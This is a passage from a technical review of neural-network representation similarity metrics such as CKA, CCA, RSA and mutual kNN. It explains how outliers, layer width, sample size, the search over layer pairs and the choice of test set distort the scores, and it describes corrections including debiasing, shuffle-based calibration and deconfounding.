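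The high CKA therefore shows that the layers in a block all respond strongly to the same few images. It gives little information about how they represent the other 90 percent, so it can't show that they compute the same thing. Each layer still applies a nonlinear transformation, with about as many inactive units as layers elsewhere.

The 2020 experiments offer better evidence for a narrower claim, that many of the layers inside a block add little to the classification. This evidence comes from linear probes and deletions, so it does not depend on CKA. In networks without a block, the probes became steadily more accurate from layer to layer, but inside a block they hardly improved. Nguyen and colleagues could also delete parts of the middle stage of a network with a block, keeping the connections that carry each group's input forward, and lose little test accuracy.

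Different outliers can also produce a low score even when two networks agree on everything else, as the last column of the table shows. This could explain why CKA between the blocks of two networks trained from different seeds was very low, while layers outside the blocks were fairly similar. The low score therefore doesn't by itself show that large networks diverge, which would contradict the finding of Kornblith and colleagues that wider networks learn more similar representations.

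Indirect evidence suggests that this happened. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component held more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and networks from different seeds became more similar. Accuracy did not fall, and for a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100 it rose from 74.0 to 75.2 percent. Still, the penalty changes what a network learns, so this doesn't prove that the original networks agreed on ordinary images. A more direct test would compare the original networks again without either seed's dominant images.

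### What happens when part of the data moves

Davari and colleagues proved a theorem that covers single outliers and whole groups. Start with a centred representation X and make a copy X′. In the copy, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is and move all the others a distance c in one direction. If S contains a share ρ of the inputs, then

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,X')=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}} .$$

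x̄_S is the mean representation of the remaining inputs, and the denominator under it is the mean squared length over all inputs. The square root contains the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. It equals d when the variance is spread evenly over d directions and 1 when all of it lies in one direction.

CKA approaches this limit because, as c grows, the gap between the two groups becomes larger than every other distance in X′. The Gram matrix of X′ approaches a multiple of a table that records only which group each input belongs to, so CKA then measures how well the original Gram matrix matches that table.

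An outlier is the case where S contains one input. After centring, moving all the other inputs away from that input is equivalent to moving it away from them. In the example with 1,000 inputs and ten features, the formula gives a limit of about 0.003 for two representations that agree on 999 inputs.

The theorem is a limited criticism of CKA. It covers only linear CKA, and because it describes an infinite distance, it doesn't show how far the inputs must move before the score drops. The limit also isn't always low. If the data already form two tight clusters of equal size, pushing them further apart leaves CKA near 1, because the original Gram matrix recorded little besides group membership. Davari and colleagues argue that the middle factor is small in practice because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. That argument is weak, since shrinking all activations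 equally leaves the ratio unchanged. A better reason to expect a low limit for a single outlier is that ρ is tiny in a large dataset.

The theorem is about false dissimilarity, but the same reasoning applies to false similarity, which is the greater risk for convergence claims. If the same subset of inputs moves far enough from the rest in two unrelated networks, both Gram matrices approach the same table of which inputs belong to the subset, and CKA approaches 1.

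### Experiments on real networks

Davari and colleagues also tested a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images and fitted linear boundaries that separated the classes with about 91 percent accuracy. They then moved the representations of a whole class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA between the original and altered versions quickly fell to zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but it had to be moved much further. This can matter in practice because training can produce such extreme inputs, as the dominant images in wide and deep networks show.

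Their experiments on raising and lowering CKA in a working classifier used the whole heat map as a training target. They minimised

$$L=L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\!\left(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right),$$

where M holds the current CKA between layers i and j, and the first term penalises departures from the original network's outputs. They reduced λ whenever validation accuracy had dropped too far and increased it otherwise. The method was flexible enough to draw pictures. The researchers made the network's CKA map resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, among other things, while accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

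They also took residual networks with two, four and five times the usual width and trained them until their maps looked like a thin network's. Accuracy went from 93.9 to 93.3 percent at two times the width, from 93.7 to 94.1 percent at four times, and from 93.7 to 93.2 percent at five times. So the block structure that distinguishes a wide network's map isn't necessary for its performance, which agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found with their penalty.

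CKA was arguably right to register a change here, because training did change the internal representations. But this means a CKA map can't tell us how a network processes its inputs, although people often read these maps that way. A related problem appeared in another experiment in the same paper, which involved no manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers got fairly high scores in both comparisons, even though their filters looked drastically different and probes showed that the layers weren't equally useful.

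Davari and colleagues say they don't want to discredit CKA, and acknowledge that the problematic changes may never occur in many applications. They advise using several metrics together, especially for downloaded models whose training the user didn't control.

### Removing, rescaling or ranking the outliers

The most direct fix is to remove the unusual inputs and recompute the score, but it is hard to decide how many to remove. In one batch of 128 images, Nguyen and colleagues found two dominant images for the 164-layer network but 14 for a network with ten times the usual width. Those 14 images are 11 percent of the batch, and the network learned to respond strongly to them, so removing them leaves out part of what it learned. When comparing two networks, it makes sense to remove the dominant inputs of both and report the score before and after.

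Changing the kernel, the function that scores the similarity of two inputs, does not remove the effect of dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel, which ignores length, and an RBF kernel, which decays with distance. Both produced weaker blocks than linear CKA. Under the cosine kernel, dominant images resemble each other and differ from the rest, while under the RBF kernel they also differ from each other. When the team removed these images, the large blocks disappeared under all three kernels.

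The RBF kernel also has a bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity decays, and at large bandwidths RBF CKA becomes equal to linear CKA. In Davari and colleagues' cluster experiment, RBF CKA collapsed along with linear CKA at bandwidths of 1 and 0.5 times the median distance between inputs. It did not collapse at 0.2 times the median, where it captures only very local relationships and is much less informative.

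Scaling every representation to unit length fixes the problem of a lone outlier. In the 1,000-input example, it brings the unrelated networks' score back to 0.01. It doesn't fix the problem when a group of inputs shares a direction, as the dominant images do. Suppose two unrelated networks have 100 features each, and each network maps the same 100 of 1,000 inputs to a single direction. After scaling to unit length, CKA is still about 0.48, compared with 0.09 without the group. The networks do agree that these inputs belong together, but the score makes them look far more similar than that.

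Newer metrics limit how much any one input can contribute. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) replaces the Gram matrix with a table of nearest neighbours. Each input's row has weights only for its k nearest neighbours, with larger weights for closer ones. The weights in each row add up to the same constant, so an input far from all the others contributes no more than an ordinary one. The resulting metric, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), stayed high when two clusters were moved apart, while CKA fell. On the layers of a residual network, MKA showed weaker blocks than CKA, and none in the later layers.

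A missing block doesn't prove that MKA is right, and MKA's results on the ReSi benchmark were mixed. Islam and colleagues found that it had the best average rank for vision models and tied with other neighbour-based metrics for graph networks, but CKA did clearly better for language models. The drawback of MKA's robustness is that it discards all information about how far apart distant inputs are.

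Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, kept all distances but used only their order. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) picks three inputs and checks whether both networks agree on which of two is closer to the third. The score is the share of triplets on which they agree, so unrelated networks get about one half. Because each input appears in only a small share of triplets, the researchers could prove how much a few inputs can change the score. If m of n inputs move anywhere at all, TSI changes by at most

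$$1-\frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)(n-m-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)} .$$

With one outlier among 1,000 inputs, the maximum is 0.003, whereas CKA in the example rose from 0.01 to 0.90. With 100 outliers, the maximum is 0.27, more than half the distance between chance and perfect agreement. The guarantee therefore protects well against stray points but much less against a subgroup as large as the dominant images in some networks. Mutual kNN similarly limits the influence of a single input if it finds neighbours by distance. If it uses inner products, one very long representation can become a near neighbour of about half the dataset.

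### Extreme activations in language models

Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small image collections and left open whether language models behave the same way. Later work has found extreme activations in language models too, mostly tied to the position of a token, a word or piece of a word for which the model computes a representation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the first token, whatever it is, sets off massive activations in the middle layers of nearly every model examined. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear transformation to it in every text and steers it towards the same direction. Full stops and line breaks can set off massive activations in a similar way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the amplification starts in one layer, after which the first token's representation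 is almost the same for every input.

This is enough to create false similarity when researchers treat individual tokens as inputs. Suppose one token in 512 is the first in its text, and two models both give it a representation 50 times as long as the others. If the models are otherwise unrelated and each has ten equal-variance features, as in the earlier example, their CKA is about 0.96. The score is high only because both models represent first tokens so differently from the rest.

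When a text is represented by the average over its tokens, the first token's influence depends on the text's length. If every text has the same length, the first token adds nearly the same vector to each average, and centring removes it. If lengths vary, that vector counts for more in short texts, so both models could end up with a dominant direction that mostly tracks text length. Using only the last token's representation avoids both effects, unless that token is itself a full stop or line break with an extreme activation.

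Some published CKA patterns are consistent with this error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family. The middle layers within a model were similar to one another, and in two of the comparisons with the 6.9-billion-parameter model they were also similar across models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception and scored low against the same large model. Shared outliers could explain the high scores, and mismatched outliers could explain the low ones, but real agreement and disagreement would look the same on a CKA map.

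Computing CKA with and without the extreme activations shows whether they account for a high score. *LastOPD* (2026), a paper on training a student language model to imitate a teacher's internal states, makes this comparison. It computes CKA between every student layer and every teacher layer on 200 texts, then repeats the calculation without the 1 percent of units with the largest average activations. In the five models it covers, the largest unit's average activation is 32 to 83 times the median unit's, and two models of the same lineage share 93 percent of their most extreme units. Related models can have the same outliers because one inherited them from the other or both inherited them from a common ancestor, so a high CKA between them is weak evidence that they converged independently.

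## How width, small samples and the search over layers raise scores by chance

The errors described so far occur when two networks have something in common, even if it is only one dominant direction or one odd photograph. But networks with nothing in common can also score well above zero, by an amount that depends on the width of their layers, the number of inputs and the number of layers a researcher tries. Larger networks are usually wider and deeper, so scores can rise with size across a family of networks even if agreement does not.

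### Why CCA reaches its maximum in wide layers

After centring, a unit's activations on n inputs are a list of n numbers that add up to zero. The first n − 1 numbers determine the last, so such lists fill a space of n − 1 dimensions. If X has at least n − 1 units, they usually span this whole space. Any weighted sum of Y's units is also a list in this space, so when X's units span it, some weighted sum of them reproduces Y's exactly, and the two have a correlation of 1. Every canonical correlation is then 1, whatever Y contains.

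Only one of the two layers has to be this wide. The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues implies that CCA gives all such layers the same score, and the proof above shows that this score is the maximum.

Narrower layers also get high scores by chance. For independent Gaussian data on n inputs, d random directions explain on average d/(n − 1) of the variance in any other centred list of n values. The expected mean squared CCA correlation is therefore the width of the wider layer divided by n − 1. For two unrelated layers of 512 units, the expected score on 1,024 inputs is 0.50.

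The variants of CCA respond differently to width, but all of them can give unrelated layers high scores. In the simulations of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, PWCCA between unrelated data rises towards its ceiling at about d = n and stays there, while mean CCA peaks near d = n and then falls in proportion to n/d. Dividing the n − 1 perfect correlations by the full width d would produce this fall, so it doesn't mean that CCA becomes more reliable in wider layers. SVCCA hardly changed with width because Gröger and colleagues kept a fixed, small number of components. The usual 99 percent variance threshold reduces chance scores much less. At d = n, it keeps about 77 percent of the components of Gaussian noise, and two unrelated layers then have a mean squared correlation of about 0.77.

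### The chance baseline of CKA

Linear CKA's chance baseline rises steadily with width, without a particular width at which the metric breaks down. Let K and L be the Gram matrices of two independent n-by-d matrices of standard Gaussian numbers. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one representation, which is about d. Each off-diagonal entry is an inner product of two unrelated vectors, with mean 0 and variance d.

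In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal products add up to about nd². The off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive, and they cancel. In the denominator, the entries are squared, so nothing cancels. The diagonal contributes nd² and the roughly n² other entries contribute n²d. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

The baseline is 0.5 at d = n and 0.8 at d = 4n. The table gives the expected scores of unrelated Gaussian layers on 1,024 inputs, with mutual kNN for comparison.

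| Width d | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA | Mutual kNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

If the widths differ, the baseline is the geometric mean of the two layers' values of d/(n + d). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. The formula gives a score that rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. The score approaches 1 only if both layers get wider.

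Width also inflates the score of networks that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations have a fixed true CKA below 1 and the number of inputs stays the same, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the layers widen. For the Gaussian data in their proof, the calculation above extends to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}}\approx b+(1-b)\,\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}},\qquad b=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

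When the true CKA is 0.25 and the sample has 1,024 inputs, the measured score is about 0.29 at a width of 64, 0.63 at 1,024 and 0.85 at 4,096. A plot of these scores against network size would look like strong convergence, even though the true CKA is the same at every width.

### Effective dimension matters more than width

Trained networks don't produce Gaussian noise. Most of their variance lies along relatively few directions, which lowers the baseline. To find out by how much, keep the activations of both networks but shuffle the inputs of the second, so that a photograph in one is matched with a random photograph in the other. Averaged over all shuffles, L has one value everywhere on its diagonal and another everywhere else. The rows of a centred Gram matrix add up to zero, so the sum of the diagonal fixes both values. Putting this average into the formula for CKA gives

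$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffle}}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1},$$

where γ is again the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions, computed on the n inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise ties the baseline of CKA to this quantity. If two layers of 4,096 units each have a participation ratio of 50 on 1,024 inputs, their baseline is 0.05 and not 0.80.

Extra units therefore raise the baseline only if they add effective dimensions, which they seem to do in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared the last layers of pairs of image models of different widths, within each of two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. The chance threshold, estimated by shuffling, rose with the combined width of the two layers, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of the wider models also have more layers, so width may not be the only cause.

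Chance similarity is thus worst when the variance is spread over many directions. A low participation ratio, which means the variance is concentrated in a few directions, reduces this problem but makes a single shared direction or outlier more likely to distort CKA.

More inputs also lower the baseline. For Gaussian layers of 4,096 units, it falls from 0.80 with 1,024 inputs to 0.09 with 40,960.

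### Baselines of the other metrics

The baseline of mutual kNN, its expected score for unrelated representations, doesn't depend on width. If two representations of n inputs are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in the second are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of its k neighbours in the first is among them with probability k/(n − 1), so this is also the expected score. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. Researchers can use the same k for every network, but they can't hold width constant in this way. The baseline rises to about 0.098 with k = 100 and n = 1,024, and to about 0.079 with k = 10 and n = 128, so raw scores computed with different k or n aren't comparable.

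RSA has a baseline near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations. It leaves out the diagonal of each dissimilarity table, and the correlation subtracts each table's average before comparing them.

Procrustes scores rise with width because a rotation in more dimensions has more freedom to fit noise. Normalised Bures similarity is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance. For Gaussian layers whose width d is much smaller than the number of inputs n, its chance baseline is about 0.85√(d/n). At d = 64 and n = 1,024, that is 0.21, compared with 0.06 for CKA. Procrustes distance is more sensitive than CKA to low-variance directions, but comparing its raw value with a chance baseline is even more important.

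### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers who compare two networks rarely know in advance which layers should match. They often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. If network A has L_A layers and network B has L_B, they search M = L_A × L_B pairs, and the best of many chance scores is higher than the average one. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum for unrelated networks by

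$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln M},$$

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores fluctuate, and C is a constant. The bound doesn't require the pairs to be independent. For independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 144 pairs, from two 12-layer networks, lies on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 2,304 pairs, from two 48-layer networks, lies 3.5 above it. In real networks, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the search contains fewer independent chances and the maximum grows more slowly.

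This makes deeper networks look more aligned, by an amount that depends on σ, the standard deviation of CKA. For Gaussian layers with 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs, σ is below 0.001, so going from 12 to 48 layers adds less than 0.001 to a baseline of 0.5. With 50 units and 50 inputs, the same change adds about 0.01.

Searching over layers can inflate the score more when layers differ in effective dimension. Suppose most pairs of layers in two unrelated networks have a baseline score of 0.1, but one pair has a baseline of 0.4. The reported maximum will be about 0.4 because the search selects the pair with the highest baseline. Deeper networks have more layers that could form such a pair, and their layers are usually wider too.

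### Removing self-comparisons

In the derivation for CKA, the chance score came entirely from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, where each input meets itself. Those entries are large in every network and carry no information about which inputs belong together. Debiased CKA leaves them out. The researcher first computes the two uncentred Gram matrices and sets their diagonals to zero. Ordinary centring would fill the diagonals again, so the next step uses a modified version,

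$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{r_i+r_j}{n-2}+\frac{t}{(n-1)(n-2)}\quad(i\ne j),\qquad \tilde K_{ii}=0,$$

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of all entries. Debiased CKA is then the cosine between the two modified matrices. Its average over all shuffles of the inputs is exactly zero, and individual scores can be slightly negative.

Statisticians had derived the underlying estimator by 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their CKA paper. Murphy and colleagues found that publications continued to use the uncorrected version, and showed how it affects comparisons between networks and brains. They used recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, covered 720 images, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854. They compared the recordings with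 two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, once with the images correctly matched, once with the images shuffled, and once with random numbers in place of the recordings.

Uncorrected CKA was high even for random numbers. Correctly matched MEG recordings scored no higher than shuffled ones, and correctly matched functional MRI recordings scored only slightly higher. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, and small but positive for correctly matched functional MRI. It detected no similarity in the MEG data, though Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing might change that. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established result that early visual areas of the brain resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

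The sizes of the brain regions alone could have produced a misleading pattern. On average, the primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. If the data from both had been only Gaussian noise, uncorrected CKA with any given network layer would have been about twice as high for the primary visual cortex.

Shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers of the same size. Murphy and colleagues suggest that uncorrected CKA partly responds to a general pattern typical of brain data, but effective dimension is a simpler explanation. Shuffling doesn't change either network's participation ratio, so shuffled recordings have the same baseline as the real ones. Independent random numbers have more effective dimensions and therefore a higher baseline.

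### Correcting for neurons nobody recorded

Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied what happens when a researcher records only some of the neurons in a population. If Q_a and Q_b neurons come from populations with effective dimensions γ_a and γ_b, and every neuron has the same variance, then

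$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}]\approx\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}} .$$

The denominator of CKA compares each set of recordings with itself. This includes comparing every neuron with itself, which makes the denominator too large and the score too low. The numerator has no such terms because it compares two different sets of neurons. For example, two samples of 200 neurons from one population with 300 effective dimensions have a true CKA of 1, but their debiased CKA is about 0.40.

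As well as removing the inputs' self-comparisons, the correction removes the neurons' self-comparisons from the denominator. Chun and colleagues tested it on recordings from two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each. They split the electrodes in one brain region into two separate sets, whose true similarity was 1 on average. Their estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while uncorrected and debiased CKA were far too low. Between the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 in the early visual area V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in the later area IT. Convolutional networks matched each area about as well as the other animal did, which Chun and colleagues say the other estimators can't reliably show.

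They also dispute Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing removes the influence of the number of neurons, which was based on random matrices scoring zero at any width. In the formula, the number of neurons multiplies the true CKA. When the true CKA is zero, the product is zero for any number of neurons, so random matrices can't reveal that influence.

The correction suits brain recordings because the electrodes pick up only a sample of the neurons. Researchers can usually record every unit of an artificial network, so there are no unrecorded units to correct for. On simulated data with a shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that the estimator's score stayed near its maximum at every width, while debiased CKA and their own method gave similar, much lower scores.

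### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Both corrections work only for CKA and similar metrics, and neither deals with the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues propose a method for any metric with a known maximum. For a single pair of layers, their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with K of at least 200.
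3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s and take a high quantile as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and a 5 percent significance level, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order.
4. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25 and a width of 4,096, the measured score was 0.85 and the baseline was 0.80. The threshold would be only slightly above 0.80, so the calibrated score is about 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which matches the true CKA.

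When the reported score is the highest among many layer pairs, the researcher must search the shuffled scores in the same way. This means shuffling the inputs once, applying that shuffle to every layer of network B, recomputing the scores for all layer pairs and recording the highest. The researcher repeats this with new shuffles and uses the recorded maxima to set the threshold. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the method doesn't have to assume that the layers are independent.

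Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't correct for the search over layers. At a 5 percent significance level, 144 independent pairs of unrelated layers would produce at least one false positive 99.9 percent of the time.

The method takes little compute for most metrics because shuffling the inputs only reorders a Gram matrix or a list of neighbours. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mutual kNN.

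Gröger and colleagues tested the single-score version on unrelated synthetic data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, drawn from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. Raw scores rose with width for most metrics, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false positive rate never exceeded 5 percent. A theorem guarantees this limit under the method's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

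The tests of power are more informative, because a method that hardly ever detects anything would also avoid false positives. Gröger and colleagues added a shared signal of a few dimensions to both representations and varied its strength. Detection rose quickly as the signal got stronger. When the noise was much stronger than the signal, raw scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6, but calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA, which makes the same correction in a different way. But the simulated signals were simple, so these tests don't show how well the method detects the many small agreements that two trained networks might have.

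To test the search over layers, they built unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, with eight times as many units as inputs. The highest CKA across layer pairs rose with depth, both raw and after they calibrated each pair separately, but it stayed level when they calibrated the maximum itself. On real vision and language models, calibrating the maximum removed most of the upward trend in CKA but not the one in mutual kNN. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues, however, that the CKA trend can disappear because the threshold for a maximum follows the layer pair with the highest baseline.

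### What a score above chance establishes

The guarantee on false positives requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that if the networks are unrelated, every way of pairing up their inputs is equally likely. Grouped inputs violate this. Suppose 1,000 images are frames from ten videos, and both networks give all frames of a video nearly the same representation. Shuffling individual frames breaks up the videos, so the shuffled scores are much too low to serve as a baseline. The researcher can instead shuffle whole videos, which leaves only ten independent units, or shuffle frames within each video, which tests whether the networks agree on anything beyond which video a frame comes from.

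Even with independent inputs, passing the test shows only that two layers are related in some way, which is to be expected when their networks process the same data. If two layers each have ten directions of equal variance and share only one, such as a sensitivity to brightness, their CKA is 0.10. With 1,000 inputs, the chance baseline is 0.01, so the pair passes easily even though the other nine directions are unrelated.

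Untrained networks might also pass the test. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero when Gröger and colleagues fed the same Gaussian noise to two unrelated random networks, but noise has little structure for a network to preserve. Photographs have much more, and two random networks that both preserve some of it would be related in the sense of the test.

Calibration also doesn't remove the errors caused by dominant directions and outliers. Two otherwise unrelated networks had a CKA of 0.76 when both gave the same input, out of 1,000, a representation 31 times the usual length. Shuffling separates the two long representations, so the chance baseline drops to about 0.003 and the calibrated score is still about 0.76.

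## How the choice of test inputs creates agreement

A similarity score compares two networks only on the inputs a researcher chose. If those inputs fall into obvious groups, such as dogs and cars, both networks' Gram matrices will show the groups, and CKA can be high even if the networks agree on nothing else. Adding more inputs of the same kind or calibrating the score doesn't fix this, because the networks do agree about the groups. But that agreement doesn't show that the rest of their representations are similar.

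### Two classes and twenty unrelated directions

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cars. Two networks each separate the classes along one direction of variance 15. Within each class, the inputs also vary along 20 directions of variance 1, and the 20 directions in one network are unrelated to those in the other. Only the class direction contributes to the numerator of CKA, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{15^2}{15^2+20\times 1^2}=\frac{225}{245}\approx 0.92 .$$

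If the researcher tests the same networks on dogs alone, every input has the same position along the class direction, and centring removes that shared position. CKA falls to the chance baseline of 20/999, or 0.02. RSA also falls, from about 0.85 to zero, when it uses squared Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation and the inputs are normally distributed.

This is another case of a dominant direction, but here the test set determines how dominant it is. With 1,900 dogs and 100 cars, the variance along the class direction drops from 15 to 2.85 and CKA drops to 0.29, although neither network has changed.

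The number of classes matters too. In the next table, the number of classes increases, but they remain equal in size and the distance between any two class centres stays the same. Both networks separate the classes equally well.

| Classes in the test set | Variance along each class direction | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Even with many classes, one direction can have high variance, because real classes are not equally far apart. A thousand kinds of object, for example, still divide broadly into animals and artefacts. If the centres of k classes were equally far apart, they would spread evenly over k − 1 directions, and no single direction would dominate.

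As with the video frames, ordinary shuffling leaves the calibrated score at about 0.92, while shuffling only within each class brings it close to zero. Mutual kNN is less vulnerable, since with k = 10 the two classes raise its chance score only from 0.005 to 0.01. But if each class had 11 members, an input's ten nearest neighbours would mostly be its classmates in both networks, and the score would be close to 1. Neighbour overlap therefore also depends on how large and dense the test set is.

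Restricting the inputs can also raise a score. Networks A and B from the four-photograph example have a CKA of 0.22 because A gives more weight to the animal and B to the brightness. On a large set of cat photographs, some bright and some dark, their representations would differ only in scale, so CKA would be 1. A test on a single class therefore measures similarity only within that class, and its score is no closer to a true one than the score from a test on many classes.

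### Similarity inherited from the raw inputs

Two photographs with nearly the same pixels usually get similar representations in the early layers of any network, so a similarity metric can show agreement even between networks that have learned nothing.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how strong this effect can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a pretrained residual network. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should share many low-level features.

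Their correction treats the similarity of the raw inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. If K₀ is the Gram matrix of the images' pixels and K is the Gram matrix of a layer, the correction subtracts the multiple of K₀ that best fits K:

$$K' = K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle_F}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle_F}.$$

The researcher does this for both networks, removes any negative eigenvalues so that the results are valid Gram matrices again, and computes CKA. For the 20 images, the random pair drops to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order. The random pair's remaining 0.43 may be mostly chance, because two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 8 have a baseline CKA of 0.42 on 20 inputs.

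In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 test set to compare a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the architecture's eight blocks, they measured the share of these pairs that scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Their correction raised the average share across blocks from 0.24 to 0.50 for CKA and from 0.02 to 0.25 for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, every trained pair scored clearly higher with corrected CKA, while none did with ordinary CKA. Beyond the fourth block, no trained pair scored clearly higher with any version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers really do differ because the two datasets contain different classes. But they acknowledge that their correction assumes the inputs have a simple additive effect, which may not hold in deep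 layers.

The correction helps most when a researcher compares scores from different test sets. Cui and colleagues took a language model pretrained on 100 languages, with English the most common, and trained separate copies of it on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian versions of one task. They expected the Russian copy to have moved furthest from the original, since Russian text differs most from English. But the rank correlation between ordinary CKA scores and the similarity between languages was −0.23, the opposite of what they expected. This happened because they had compared each copy with the original on text in its own language, and the Russian test sentences made almost any two models look alike. After the correction, the correlation was 0.72. Both correlations rest on only four languages, but the change of sign is hard to dismiss.

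The benefit of the correction nearly disappears when every comparison uses the same images. For 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the correction raised CKA's average correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images from 0.139 to 0.145. Cui and colleagues say that ordinary CKA is adequate within a single dataset.

Subtracting the pixel similarity K₀ also removes little of the class structure that produced the 0.92 in the earlier example, because two photographs of dogs may have hardly any pixel values in common. Cui and colleagues tried subtracting the previous layer's similarity structure instead. This improved detection in deep blocks, but it also discards everything the earlier layers computed.

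### Networks that read a single pixel

A more serious error occurs when two networks rely on different features that happen to be arranged alike in the test set. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Their simplest example compares two systems on points in a plane. One system measures similarity by the distance between points, the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the points form two clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are separated in both distance and angle, and the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. When the same systems are tested on clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but in the same direction from the origin, the correlation is low.

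The researchers then built the effect into image classifiers. They trained one convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and others on copies in which the position of a single coloured pixel indicated the class. The networks trained on the altered images relied on the pixel completely, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. The ordinary network ignored it.

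The researchers varied the layout of the ten pixel positions. In one condition, they searched for positions whose distances from each other matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network, with a rank correlation above 0.90. If that network represented cats and dogs as similar, the cat pixel and the dog pixel were close together. In two other conditions, the pixel distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the network's distances.

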